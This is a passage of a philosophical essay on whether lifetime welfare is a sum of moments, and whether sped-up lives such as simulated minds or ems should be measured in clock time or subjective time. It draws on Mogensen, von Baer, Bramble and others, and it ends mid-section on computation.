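# Lifetime Welfare in Sped-Up Lives: Adding Up Moments or Judging the Shape of the Whole

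## What it means to speed up a life

Lifetime welfare (many philosophers say "well-being") is how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about how it relates to the good and bad moments in a life. The possibility of minds that run on computers adds a puzzle about time. A program can run faster or slower and still go through the same steps. If a computer could run a conscious mind, the same life, with the same experiences, could take eighty years or a single month.

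In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) imagines that tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death, down to the level of molecules. After she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her whole neural life on a computer several times at different speeds. Some runs take decades, and others take less than an hour. Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that consciousness does not depend on the material a mind is made of, so each run creates a new person whose experiences feel exactly like Simone's, whatever the speed.

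Many people find it natural to think that the fast copy's life is worth as much to her as the slow copy's life, since she could never tell the difference. But there is some reason to think it is worth less, because pleasures are ordinarily better when they last longer, and hers were much shorter. Anyone persuaded by this reason should also accept that a life with more misery than happiness is worth more when sped up, because the misery would be shorter too.

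### Welfare and the two kinds of time

Momentary welfare is how well someone is faring at a particular time. It is low during a migraine, for example, and higher an hour after the migraine lifts. Lifetime welfare is how well someone's life goes as a whole. Both terms are neutral about what welfare consists in. Hedonists think it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, and preference theorists think it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists include goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whose value does not depend entirely on how the person feels about them.

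The puzzle about speed is most acute for pleasure and pain, but giving up hedonism does not remove it. Mogensen points to two philosophers who favour desire-based theories and care about duration. Dorsey gives longer-held desires more weight because they affect more of the times in a person's life, and Heathwood thinks it matters how long a person both wants something and has it. They too would need to say whether a wish that a very fast mind holds for one minute counts as lasting one minute or nearly two years.

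Clock time is the time that an ideal clock travelling with the subject would measure. The clock has to travel with the subject because, under relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about how much time separates two events, but they all agree on how much time passes between them on the subject's own clock. Physicists call this proper time. An astronaut who returns from a near-light-speed voyage younger than her twin has not lived at a different speed in the relevant sense, because less time has passed on her own clock and she has had correspondingly less experience.

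Subjective time is duration measured by how much experience the subject goes through. Philosophers disagree about what this consists in. Some would count the separate frames into which perception may divide, while others look to the pace of thought relative to outside events. The subject's beliefs about how much time has passed don't settle the matter. As Mogensen says, someone who has six minutes of pain but believes throughout that it lasts five is no better off for the mistake. A fast mind also doesn't have to feel that time is dragging. If the simulation speeds up Simone's surroundings too, an afternoon will feel exactly as long to her fast copy as it did to Simone.

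### Sped-up, brief and condensed lives

The word "compressed" could describe three different kinds of life. A sped-up life has the same sequence of experiences as another life but takes less clock time, as in the hour-long run of Simone's simulation.

A life that is short in subjective time contains little experience, however fast it runs. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of "ems", software emulations of scanned human brains, in which such lives would be common. Ems would make "spurs", copies that start work at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. Many spur tasks would take about an hour of subjective time.

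A condensed life keeps the main events of another life and leaves out the stretches between them. Suppose the engineers ran only the turning points in Simone's recording: the week she met her husband, the day her business failed, and the birth of a grandson. This would leave out most of her experience, including all of her commuting.

Brief, sped-up and condensed lives are easy to confuse. A spur that runs at a thousand times human speed finishes its hour of work in 3.6 seconds, so its life is both brief and sped-up. At human speed, the same spur would still have a brief life. Most people would probably say that an hour is far too short for a life. They may well be right about the spur, but this is much less clear for Simone's fast copy, whose hour contains a childhood, a marriage and an old age. The sped-up life is the main case for the theory of welfare because it keeps the experiences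 the same and changes only how long they take. Condensing a life also changes the amount of experience, so a judgment about a condensed life reflects both changes.

The speed factor, k, is how many times faster a sped-up life runs than the original. The conversion is a division:

clock length = original length ÷ k

An 80-year life has 29,200 days, leaving out leap days.

| Speed factor (k) | The 80-year life takes | One year of it takes | One day of it takes |
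|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 years | 1 year | 24 hours |
| 10 | 8 years | 36.5 days | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 | about 29 days | 8.8 hours | 86 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | about 42 minutes | 32 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

If Simone lived to 80, a run that fits her life into an hour has a k of about 700,000. Values below 1 stretch a life, so at k = 0.001 her 80 years would take 80,000 years.

### Von Baer's short-lived people

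The naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer worked out the month-long and the 42-minute life in a speech that opened the Russian Entomological Society in October 1860, collected in *Reden gehalten in wissenschaftlichen Versammlungen* (second edition, 1886). He wanted to persuade his audience that living nature is constant change, and that animals and plants look permanent only because people use too small a measure of time. He argued that the basic measure is the time a person needs to become conscious of a sense impression, which he put at between a tenth and a sixth of a second, or six to ten "moments of life" per second. He thought creatures with a quicker measure live through more in an hour, and he was confident that rabbits, with their fast pulse, experience a good deal more in a given time than cattle do.

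He then cut a human life to a thousandth of its length. The man he imagined is frail at 29 days old. The man's pulse is a thousand times as fast as ours, he still takes in six to ten impressions between heartbeats, and he loses nothing of his inner life. He can follow a musket ball in flight. If he was born at new moon, he has watched the moon grow, shrink and disappear, and in old age he concludes that the nights will stay dark for ever.

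A second cut by a thousand leaves a life of 40 to 42 minutes. A philosopher born at six on a summer evening warns his grandchildren that the sun is sinking and that the cold will wipe out the human race within a generation or two. Flowers look unchanging to him. He could see one open only by watching it for half his life, and von Baer thought this out of the question for someone to whom twenty minutes would be worth as much as forty years are to us. Von Baer also describes the opposite case, a life of 80,000 years in which a year seems to pass in eight and three-quarter hours and the sun seems to drag a fiery tail across the sky.

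The remark about twenty minutes is the closest von Baer comes to a claim about welfare, and it is about how tedious it would be to watch a flower. Unlike Simone's simulation, his thought experiment speeds up the people but not the rest of nature, so they keep a human capacity for experience but have very different experiences. The man who lives for a month never sees the seasons change. To the man who lives for 42 minutes, everything organic except his fellow humans seems lifeless. Simone's copy gets every summer that Simone had, because the simulation runs her world at her own speed. A strict comparison of one life at two speeds must speed up the world along with the person.

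William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, retold the case to show how much creatures might differ in the durations they feel. He supposed that we could distinguish 10,000 events in a second instead of barely 10. If a life still held the same number of impressions, it might be a thousand times shorter, and we would live less than a month. James conflated von Baer's two cases by putting the animals whose movements an observer can only infer into the month-long life, when they belong to the 42-minute one. His condition about impressions is still valuable as an early way of spelling out subjective time, because it makes explicit that the number of impressions passing through the mind stays constant when the life gets shorter. James thought it rash to deny that such differences, apart from superhuman lifespans, exist somewhere in the animal kingdom. Neither his argument nor von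 Baer's depends on whether the month-long life would be worse for the person who had it.

### Why digital minds make the case more than fanciful

Von Baer had to stipulate a heart and nerves that work a thousand times faster than normal, whereas the speed of software can be set. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster, so a faster life could be bought. His typical em is a "kilo-em", which runs at k = 1,000 and would live through 80 years in von Baer's 29 days.

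Such a mind would fit awkwardly into the ordinary physical world. Hanson calculates that a body it could control naturally would be about a millimetre tall, and that two kilo-ems would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light travels 15 kilometres in 50 microseconds, which at k = 1,000 is a twentieth of a second of subjective time, so a message and its reply would take at least a tenth of a subjective second.

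Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a draft of a chapter published in 2021, argue that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. They infer this from the speed of the components. Computer clocks tick at gigahertz rates, millions of times faster than neurons fire, and electronic signals can travel faster than nerve signals by a similar margin. The estimate of thousands looks safer than the estimate of millions, because the speedup depends heavily on how much hardware is available. A brain has billions of cells working at once, and a processor may need many operations to reproduce a single event in one of them, so a chip that ticks a million times faster than a neuron does not by itself yield a mind that thinks a million times faster.

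Shulman and Bostrom also draw a conclusion about welfare that the nineteenth-century authors did not. They write, in a single sentence, that if a digital mind fits thousands of subjective years into one calendar year, subjective time seems to be the correct measure of how much well-being it gains from a longer life. Speed is one of several ways in which they think a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more well-being out of a given resource than a human can. If clock time is the right measure, extra speed adds no welfare in this way, although cheap copying and more intense pleasures might still make super-beneficiaries possible. Mogensen's paper is largely an attack on the assumption that subjective time is the right measure.

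Sped-up digital minds are still speculative. Hanson's book works out what would follow if brain emulations became cheap, which he thinks might happen within a century or so. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, but philosophers are far from agreeing on that. Still, the digital case is easier to accept than von Baer's, because ordinary computers already run the same program at different clock speeds, through the same states in the same order, but nobody has established that any program has welfare.

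### Is it a sum, and in which time?

Whether Simone's fast copy has a worse life than her slow copy depends on two questions, and answering one does not settle the other.

Additivity is the view that lifetime welfare equals the sum of momentary welfare over the life. Holists think that it depends on more than the amounts of momentary welfare, for instance on their order or on how events in the life are related. On their view, a life that climbs from misery to happiness may be better than one that falls from happiness to misery, even if both have the same total.

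The other question is whether to measure welfare in clock time or subjective time. Suppose that Simone's life was good on the whole, and that a copy lives it at k = 1,000. Someone who accepts additivity and measures by the clock must conclude that the copy's life is worth a thousandth of Simone's, because every pleasure and pain in it lasts a thousandth as long. If they measure in subjective time instead, the two lives are worth the same. The answer is less clear for holists. Events in the fast life happen in the same order, so failure still comes before success. But a recovery that took Simone forty years now takes about two weeks by the clock, and a holist who thinks it matters how long or how steeply a life improves will have to say which kind of time to measure that improvement in.

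## Additivity: lifetime welfare as a sum of moments

Suppose someone spends four hours at a welfare level of +3 and then one hour at −5. If welfare adds up over time, those five hours are worth (4 × 3) − (1 × 5) = 7 to her. Real levels drift from moment to moment, so the general statement of additivity uses an integral:

V = ∫₀ᵀ w(t) dt

Here w(t) is momentary welfare at time t, T is the length of the life, and V is lifetime welfare. Philosophers often draw a life as a curve, with age on the horizontal axis and momentary welfare on the vertical axis. Bramble (2018), in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, describes lifetime welfare on the additive view as the area under that curve, with stretches below zero counting as negative area.

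Momentary welfare is a level, while lifetime welfare has the units of a level multiplied by a duration, just as distance is speed multiplied by time. Knowing that someone was at +3 therefore doesn't tell you how much welfare she accumulated unless you also know how long she stayed there. The five hours above add up to 7 level-hours, or 420 level-minutes, and either unit works if we use it for every life. But we can't apply the formula until we say what counts as an hour, which for Simone's fast copy means choosing between clock time and subjective time.

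The location of zero matters too. A life of 30 years at +4 beats one of 80 years at +1, by 120 to 80. If every level is raised by one, the longer life wins, by 160 to 150. An additivist therefore has to set zero at the level where an extra hour makes a life neither better nor worse. In *Back to Bentham?*, a paper on measuring pleasure and pain, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) think experience has such a point. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. In the same way, they argue, different circumstances can produce an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that neutral experience is the same each time.

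### What the sum requires

Additivity usually comes as part of a larger package, atomism. Raibley (2016), in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, lists three commitments that atomists tend to share:

- Moments come first in explanation. A good year is good because of the good moments in it, and not the other way round.
- How well someone is doing at a moment depends only on that moment. Philosophers call this internalism about momentary welfare.
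- Order is irrelevant when we work out the value of a longer stretch from its parts.

Summing momentary welfare requires that order be irrelevant, but the irrelevance of order doesn't establish that we should sum, because averaging also ignores order, as Raibley notes. Forty years at +5 and eighty years at +5 have the same average, though the longer life has twice the sum. Averaging would remove the puzzle about Simone's copies, because running a whole life faster at a constant rate leaves its average unchanged. But averaging is hard to believe. If a very happy woman lived ten more years that were happy but slightly less so, her average would fall, and averaging would imply that the extra years made her life worse.

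*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman 1991) distinguishes two ways of relating a life's value to the values of its moments. In composition, we start with the moments and work out the value of the life. In decomposition, we start with the value of the life and assign each moment its share. The moments can add up to the whole in either case, just as a restaurant bill is the sum of the prices of the dishes and also the sum of the shares the diners divide it into. Velleman rejects additivity in both forms.

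Additivity doesn't strictly require internalism either. A philosopher could value each moment by its place in the whole life and then add up the results. But if anything may count towards a moment's value, the equation has almost no content, because we could take whatever value we found in the life as a whole and spread it over the moments until the sum came out right. Broome, in *The value of living longer*, calls this strategy dispersion and thinks it needs a justification in every case. Additivity is an interesting claim only if we can say how someone is doing at a moment without first knowing what her life is worth.

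### Separability of times

Times in a life are separable if we can compare what might happen at some of them without knowing what happens at the others. Suppose a woman would enjoy a holiday by the sea this summer at level 6 and one in the mountains at level 5. She would enjoy the sea just as much if she had also gone there last summer. If times are separable, the sea is better for her this year, whatever she did last year.

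Bramble disagrees, and in *Replies to Bradley, Rosati, and Visak* (2021) he stands by a theory on which a pleasure adds to lifetime welfare only if the person has not already had pleasure from a similar experience. On that theory, the mountains are better if she went to the sea last year. For an additivist, last year's trip matters only if it affects how much she enjoys this one, for example by leaving her bored with beaches.

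Separability takes us most of the way to the sum. Take lives of equal length and divide them into three or more periods. A standard theorem about measurement shows that if a ranking of these lives is continuous, and separable for every group of periods, then we can represent it as a sum:

V = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + … + fₙ(wₙ)

Each period still has its own function, so childhood might count for less than the prime of life, as Michael Slote believed. Neutrality between times rules this out by making all the functions the same function, f. The only remaining question is scale. Going from level 5 to level 10 might more than double what an hour contributes. If so, the additivist takes f(w), rather than the original score w, as the proper measure of momentary welfare.

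Kahneman and colleagues make a similar argument. They assume that every instant gets the same weight whenever it occurs, and they derive integration over time as the rule for evaluating a whole episode, such as a medical procedure or a safari together with the slide shows that follow it. They apply this rule only where we have already decided to judge an outcome by how it feels, and they do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters in life. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems with two of their axioms, separability and time neutrality. Anyone who rejects the sum must reject one of those two axioms or deny that momentary welfare has a suitable scale.

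Broome's best-known discussion of how welfare at different times combines is in his book *Weighing Lives* (2004). In the essay on longevity, he shows that separability implies much more when applied to a whole population. He describes two countries where exactly two people are alive at any time, all at the same constant level of welfare, and a new person appears the instant someone dies. People live for 80 years in one country and 40 in the other. The two countries look the same at every moment, so if times are separable, they are equally well off. Broome thinks this is surely wrong, because it is good for a person to live longer.

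His objection applies to what he calls complete utilitarianism, which adds up welfare across people as well as times and so ignores which moments belong to the same person. It does not count against the formula for a single life, on which 80 years at a given positive level are worth twice as much to someone as 40. Someone can accept that formula for each life without adding up welfare across people.

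### Why add?

One reason to accept additivity is that the date of a pleasure or pain does not seem to matter in itself. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". People do not always feel this way about their own lives. Derek Parfit imagines waking up in hospital and learning that you either had a very intense pain yesterday or will have a mild one tomorrow. Most people would hope that they had already had the intense pain.

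Bramble quotes a reply by David Boonin, who imagines that the hospital patient is your child. Boonin asks whether you would rather hear that your son suffered a thousand units of pain yesterday or that he will suffer a hundred tomorrow. He would much prefer the hundred and expects that you would too, because he thinks we are more objective about people we love than about ourselves. This is only one philosopher's reaction, but it seems right, and it suggests that our relief about past pain is a poor guide to how good a life is. Neutrality between past and future does not establish additivity by itself, since averaging is just as neutral.

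Additivity is also simple, because the same rule gives the value of an hour, a year and a life, as well as the size of a harm. Bramble discusses Ben Bradley's example of stubbing his toe, which hurt a lot for a short time, hurt somewhat for about a week, and then stopped hurting. On the additive view, the harm is just the area that the pain removed from under the curve.

A problem for this simple view is that it lets enough pleasure outweigh any pain. Raibley asks us to compare a life with 1,000 units of pleasure and no pain to one with 1,011 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. The additivist has to say that the second is better by one unit, but Raibley suggests that someone could rationally prefer the painless life. The additivist may answer that if 10 units of pain seem worse than 11 units of pleasure seem good, we probably gave the pain too low a number. That answer is fair as long as the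 additivist can measure pain without relying on which life people prefer.

Additivity suits hedonism especially well, and the leading defenders of additivity, Fred Feldman and Bradley, are hedonists. Pleasures happen at particular times and have an intensity and a duration, so a hedonist can multiply intensity by duration. Feldman divides time into tiny, non-overlapping intervals and builds a life's value from facts such as Jones's being happy to degree +12 at noon on a certain day.

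It is harder to say when an achievement benefits someone. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, give the example of a Nobel laureate who is anxious about the prize beforehand, numb with surprise when she wins it, and not inclined to dwell on it afterwards. If the prize made her life better, it is not obvious when. They defend additivity by broadening momentary welfare to include how the present relates to a person's past and expected future, which is one way to count a life's shape within its moments. A hedonist does not need this broader account, because he can say that a prize she never enjoyed did her no good.

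### Velleman on adding across contexts

Velleman thinks we should not be surprised that momentary welfare fails to add up, because values rarely do. Two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one, since a second is worth less to someone who already has the first. An egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the egg roll and the sauce are worth separately. The natural reply is that egg rolls are only a means to welfare. If the second one does you less good than the first, it adds less to your welfare, so the difference is already counted when we add up welfare itself.

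Velleman answers that this works only if we assess both amounts in the same context. When we ask how someone is doing financially, we count her second million as helping her less than her first, but we ignore how her money interacts with her health or her grief. When we ask how she is doing emotionally, we ignore her money. So we can't find her overall welfare by adding the two, even if we measure both in the same unit.

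Velleman compares this to working out how unusual a person is. Red hair is rare, and a hot temper may be rare too, but if the two tend to go together, someone who has both is less unusual than we would think from multiplying the chances. He believes that judgments about a moment similarly leave out how its events interact with earlier and later ones, so we aren't justified in adding them up.

The comparison with probability also suggests how an additivist should respond. Multiplying the chances gives the right answer when the traits are independent. Velleman has shown that moments need not add up, but whether they do depends on whether the moments interact. A hedonist will say that they don't. If the value of a pleasure depends entirely on how it feels, judging each moment on its own leaves nothing out. Feldman insists on choosing basic units of value that no change of context could cancel.

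To show that moments do interact, Velleman relies on examples such as rising and declining lives and misfortunes from which people later learn. The argument about contexts explains how those examples could be right but gives little independent reason to believe them. In a note, he allows an exception for a person who spends a whole life semiconscious and inactive. He thinks a life with so little story in it would be worth just the sum of its moments.

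Nebel raises a related difficulty in *The Sum of Well-Being*. We can add lengths because we can lay rods end to end, so to add welfare we need some way to join the things that have it. One option is to join segments of a life over time. Nebel concludes that this proposal and its rivals all commit us to highly controversial claims about the good. For segments of a life, addition requires that if one segment is better than another, it stays better whatever we join them both to. This is separability again, which a holist will reject for the same reasons as before.

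### Bramble on whether there is anything to add

Bramble thinks there is lifetime welfare but no momentary welfare, and no such thing as how well someone fared in a given year. If he is right, additivists are adding up something that does not exist.

Bramble also argues that only lifetime welfare matters for its own sake. A newly serviced car may be "doing well", but this is not real welfare, because it does not matter for its own sake. Parents of a newborn want her to have the best whole life she can. They want her childhood to be happy for the sake of that life, and not also for the sake of the childhood itself. If every stretch of time mattered separately, we would have to count the value of an 80-year life, then the value of each of its roughly 2.5 billion seconds, then the value of each pair of seconds, and so on, which would make people far more fortunate than anyone is.

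Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, replies that this is ordinary double counting. If Connie and Tatjana are each happy to degree 10, there are 20 units of value between them, and we don't get 40 by counting each woman and then the pair. Bradley treats some things as basic, which for a hedonist are episodes of pleasure and pain. The value of a day or a life comes from the basics that occur in it, so a happy childhood can have value while its pleasures are counted only once in the value of the life.

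In his reply to Bradley, Bramble says that a pleasure has no value of its own and is good for someone only because of its role in her whole life. Even if he is right, additivity could still be true, because a life's welfare can equal the sum of what its parts contribute even if the parts don't explain the value of the whole. To refute additivity, he needs the further claim that the same pleasure can contribute different amounts to different lives. His theory about repeated pleasures implies this, but few additivists will find that theory more plausible than their own.

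Bramble's other argument is that nobody has a credible theory of momentary welfare. Pleasures take time, so nobody can have one at an instant, which has no duration. We might instead define a moment as the shortest time in which anyone can feel a pleasure. Suppose this is one second and someone's life lasts one minute. If we cut her life into sixty separate seconds, we miss any one-second pleasure that starts in the middle of one second and ends in the middle of the next. But if we let moments start anywhere, there are infinitely many of them, and we may count the same pleasure infinitely many times.

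This problem goes away if w is a rate. A car covers no distance at an instant, but it has a speed then because of where it is just before and after. Likewise, someone in the middle of a pleasure can be at level 6 at an instant. If the pleasure lasts one second, it contributes 6 level-seconds no matter when it starts, and the integral counts it once. The additivist has to relax internalism slightly, because a person's level at an instant now depends on the second or so around it.

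Bramble points out that a hedonist could do without moments and let pleasures and pains count directly towards lifetime welfare, with longer ones counting for more. If each counts in proportion to its intensity and its length, the total is the same as the sum of moments.

The argument is a bigger problem for additivists who are not hedonists. Bramble imagines a copy of our Earth that exists for only an instant. Nobody on it could have achieved anything or know anything, since achievement and knowledge depend on a history. Considering the surrounding second does not help, because that history may be decades long. An additivist who values achievement and knowledge would have to relax internalism a great deal, which makes it harder to say how they differ from a holist.

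### The oyster

The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart noticed in *The Nature of Existence* (second volume, 1927) that a life with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain would be worth more than any excellent human life if it lasted long enough. Roger Crisp turned this into a choice in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). You are a soul waiting to be born, and an angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, popular and cheerful, and will die at 77. The oyster will have only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask to be Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

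If Haydn's welfare level is a constant +100 and the oyster's is +0.01, Haydn's life totals 77 × 100 = 7,700 level-years, which the oyster matches after 770,000 years. However good the human life is, the oyster's total is higher once its lifespan exceeds the human total divided by the oyster's level.

Most people would choose Haydn. Bramble similarly doubts that adding a great many barely pleasant moments to a life, such as further licks of a lollipop, would make anyone much more fortunate. In *Aggregation within lives*, Temkin (2009) argues that principles opposed to adding sometimes apply within a single life as well as between lives, and that we should therefore give up a widely accepted picture of self-interest.

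McTaggart accepted the conclusion. He expected some moralists to find it repugnant but saw no reason to think they would be right. A further defence is that nobody can really imagine 770,000 years, and people who try probably imagine getting bored. The oyster's level of welfare never falls, so it can't be getting bored.

Another argument for preferring the oyster's life to Haydn's proceeds by small steps. Making Haydn's life a tenth less good at each moment but twice as long seems to improve it, and raises its total welfare by 80 per cent. After 88 such changes, welfare at each moment is below the oyster's. If each life is better than the one before it, the last is better than Haydn's. Someone who prefers Haydn's life has to say which step was not an improvement, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

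John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures would let us add up moments without choosing the oyster. If no amount of the oyster's pleasure can equal one of Haydn's, we can total each kind separately and use the lower total only to break ties. But somewhere between Haydn's pleasures and the oyster's there would have to be two that are almost alike, where a brief experience of one is better than a million years of the other. That is also hard to accept, though perhaps no harder than choosing the oyster. The case does count against additivity, but in my view less decisively than it first appears to, because the alternatives also have strange results.

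Fast minds would make the choice less remote. At k = 1,000,000, a program that felt only the oyster's mild pleasure would live through 770,000 subjective years in about nine months. If subjective time is the right measure, its total welfare would exceed Haydn's within a year.

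## Whether the sum runs over clock time or subjective time

To compare the two kinds of time on the additive view, suppose that speeding up a life leaves every level of welfare unchanged and only packs the moments closer together. If w(t) is Simone's level at age t, her copy's level at clock time t is w(kt), and the copy's life ends at L = T/k instead of T. Adding up over clock time gives:

∫₀ᴸ w(kt) dt = (1/k) ∫₀ᵀ w(s) ds = V/k

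Here s stands for kt, which is the copy's subjective time provided that a subjective year is as much experience as a human at ordinary speed has in a year. If we sum over s instead of t, the factor 1/k disappears and the copy's life is worth V, as much as Simone's.

The two answers can differ enormously. Eighty years at level +90 come to 7,200 level-years. If the same life is lived at a million times human speed, it totals only 0.0072 level-years in clock time, less than an oyster at level +0.01 accumulates in one year. In subjective time the total is still 7,200, and the oyster would need 720,000 years to match it.

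The clock measure also gives slower runs higher totals. At k = 0.001 the same experiences would total 7.2 million level-years, so the engineers could make Simone's copy a thousand times better off than Simone by slowing down the run. They could even turn a neutral life into a good one. Suppose a woman spends forty years at +5 and forty at −5, for a total of zero. If the engineers run the bad half ten times faster, her total rises to 200 − 20 = 180, although she goes through the same misery and it seems to her to last just as long.

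### Proper time

If welfare is summed over clock time, the clock has to be one that travels with the subject, or travel alone could change how good a life is. Suppose Simone's simulation runs on a spaceship travelling at 87 per cent of the speed of light. The run takes 80 years by the ship's clock and about 160 years by clocks on Earth. If welfare built up in Earth time, travelling would double her copy's lifetime welfare.

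Mogensen avoids this by using proper time. For something that moves at speed v relative to an observer whose clock reads t, proper time is

τ = ∫ √(1 − v²/c²) dt

where c is the speed of light. For the copy on the spaceship, τ is 80 years.

Proper time is distinct from subjective time, though it may sound the same because it is time from the subject's own point of view. Kalish defends the distinction in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis that replies to Mogensen at length. Proper time applies to a stone in the same way as to a person, so it does not depend on how any mind experiences or estimates duration. Two minds side by side could share the same proper time and still run at very different speeds.

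### Lives that feel the same

An anonymous blog post, *The Value of Time* (2015), imagines that God offers you a choice between two universes before you are born. Your life would go exactly the same way in both, but in one everything happens a trillion times as fast. Eighty years there would take 2.5 milliseconds, and you would never notice. It is hard to see how this could make your life worse. As the blogger remarks, we wouldn't expect our lives to improve if everything in them took twice as long.

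Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) turns this thought into an argument. Its example compares five minutes of pain with ten minutes of the same pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast. Applied to Simone, the argument goes like this:

1. Every run of the simulation feels exactly the same from the inside.
2. If two experiences feel exactly the same, they are equally good or bad in themselves.
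3. So, as far as welfare depends on how a life feels, every run is worth the same.
4. The runs differ hugely in clock time but do not differ in subjective time.
5. So subjective time is the right measure of how long good and bad experiences last.

Mogensen treats the move to the conclusion as an inference to the best explanation. He is willing to grant it if the runs are equally good, but he denies that anyone has given a good reason to think they are. The inference is also questionable, because the runs might be equally good for a reason unrelated to duration. In the 2023 version of his paper, Mogensen gave some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration has any basic importance.

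Vacchablogga also considers an argument for summing over clock time. We can describe a five-minute pain as three hundred one-second pains in a row, and a ten-minute pain as six hundred. The longer pain is then more pain, and more pain is worse. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only if all else is equal, and here the apparent speed of time differs. One could add that the count depends on the unit. Simone's slow life contains more seconds than her fast one, but both contain the same number of headaches and of throbs in each headache.

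The choice of measure also matters for ordinary people. Psychologists find that time seems to pass more slowly when we are in pain and more quickly when we feel good. If welfare depends on felt length, our pains are worse and our pleasures less good than we would judge from clock time. Vacchablogga takes this to support pessimism about life. Mogensen notes that it could explain why some philosophers think intense suffering outweighs equally intense happiness of the same clock duration.

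Not everyone's intuitions favour subjective time. The 2015 blogger asks whether you would rather endure an hour of torture or a single second of torture that seems like an hour, and thinks it might be reasonable to choose the second "to get it over quicker". But if your life then goes on at normal speed, that choice also gives you almost an hour more for other things, so it is not a clean test of which kind of time matters. The blogger also suggests that the wish to get past a pain makes most sense if time really moves, and that a short life looks no worse than a long one if past and future events are equally real, like things in different places. That doesn't seem to settle much, because a long wall is bigger than a short one even though all its parts are equally real.

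*Subjective Duration*, a draft paper by Lee (2013), contains a better test, because the clock time is the same in both options. You must choose between two one-hour sessions of equally intense pain. In one, your brain runs at twice its normal speed, so the session is just like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is the session at normal speed.

Yet Lee doubts that anything in the experience justifies this preference. He thinks experience is a series of short episodes. Each episode can present events as brief or drawn out, but the series as a whole has no felt length. It only seems to have lasted a certain time when the person looks back. And how long a pain seems in retrospect can't be what makes a long pain bad, because it would hardly comfort us to learn that a drug will make an hour of agony seem short afterwards.

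If Lee is right, the reason the first premise of the argument is true also makes the second look false. The runs feel the same because how a whole experience feels doesn't determine its length. But then five minutes of constant pain also feel the same as fifteen, since we can match each moment t of the shorter experience with the moment 3t of the longer one. Lee accepts this, though he calls it paradoxical. He adds that hedonism may therefore be ill-defined, because it requires us to say how much pain there is.

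### Pairing up the moments

Mogensen uses a similar match to attack the second premise. He first asks when two experiences that unfold over time feel the same. We should compare them moment by moment and ask whether, at any moment, the subject could tell from how things feel which one she is having. It isn't enough to ask whether she could tell them apart at the end, because someone who has one minute of pain and false memories of five earlier minutes may end up in the same state as someone who has had six minutes of pain, but the six minutes are clearly worse.

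To compare how the two lives feel, we must decide which moments to pair. If we pair them by clock time, Simone's life and her copy's feel very different. At k = 1,000, one day after both lives begin, Simone is a newborn and her copy is nearly three. If we pair them by subjective time, the two lives feel exactly alike. But choosing either pairing already assumes that its kind of time is the relevant one.

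A more neutral proposal is that two experiences feel the same if there is some way to pair their moments so that the subject could never tell paired moments apart. In Mogensen's counterexample, a mind feels a constant pain for exactly one second and then ceases to exist. It remembers only the last few milliseconds, so it has no idea how long the pain has been going on. In a second case, the same mind has the same pain for two seconds. The function f(t) = 2t pairs every moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one, and the moments in each pair feel the same. On the neutral proposal the two pains therefore feel the same, so by the second premise they are equally bad, but surely the two-second pain is worse.

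A reader of Mogensen's summary of the paper, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, objected that we can also pair the numbers from 0 to 1 with the numbers from 0 to 2, and nobody concludes that the ranges are the same. Mogensen replied that his definition also requires that the subject be unable to tell the paired moments apart. This makes the definition more plausible than one that requires only a pairing, but the objection still shows why it fails, because matching the quality of every moment doesn't determine the quantity of the whole.

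Lee and Mogensen therefore draw opposite lessons from nearly the same construction. Lee concludes that there is no intrinsic difference in experience between a short constant pain and a long one, while Mogensen concludes that experiences can match in this way and still differ in value. Mogensen's conclusion is easier to believe, because if two seconds of agony were no worse than one for a mind without memory, a year of agony would be no worse either.

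A defender of subjective time can accept the counterexample but deny that it applies to Simone. The two-second pain is the one-second pain with another second of pain added. But every thought and twinge in either of Simone's lives, slow or fast, has exactly one counterpart in the other, so her slow life contains nothing extra. The added pain may be our only reason for being confident that the longer pain is worse, and if so, that confidence should not carry over to Simone.

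The defender can also offer a stricter pairing. If the memoryless mind runs at the same speed in both cases, it goes through twice as many neural firings, or steps of computation, in two seconds as in one. If we pair experiences by the steps that produce them, the one-second pain has only enough steps to match the first half of the two-second pain, while Simone's two lives match to the end. This pairing doesn't refer to felt duration, so it avoids the circularity Mogensen complains about. But the defender needs some reason to count steps instead of seconds. The pairing also has trouble with a pain that consists in a mind's staying in one unchanging state, because there are no steps to count. Kalish lists such static states among the possible counterexamples to subjective time.

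### Identical computations and paused programs

One reason to count steps comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, passes through a sequence of configurations according to fixed rules. The model specifies the order of the configurations but not how long the machine spends in each. If a mind is just such a computation, every run of Simone's simulation is the same computation, and it might seem that how long a run takes cannot matter.

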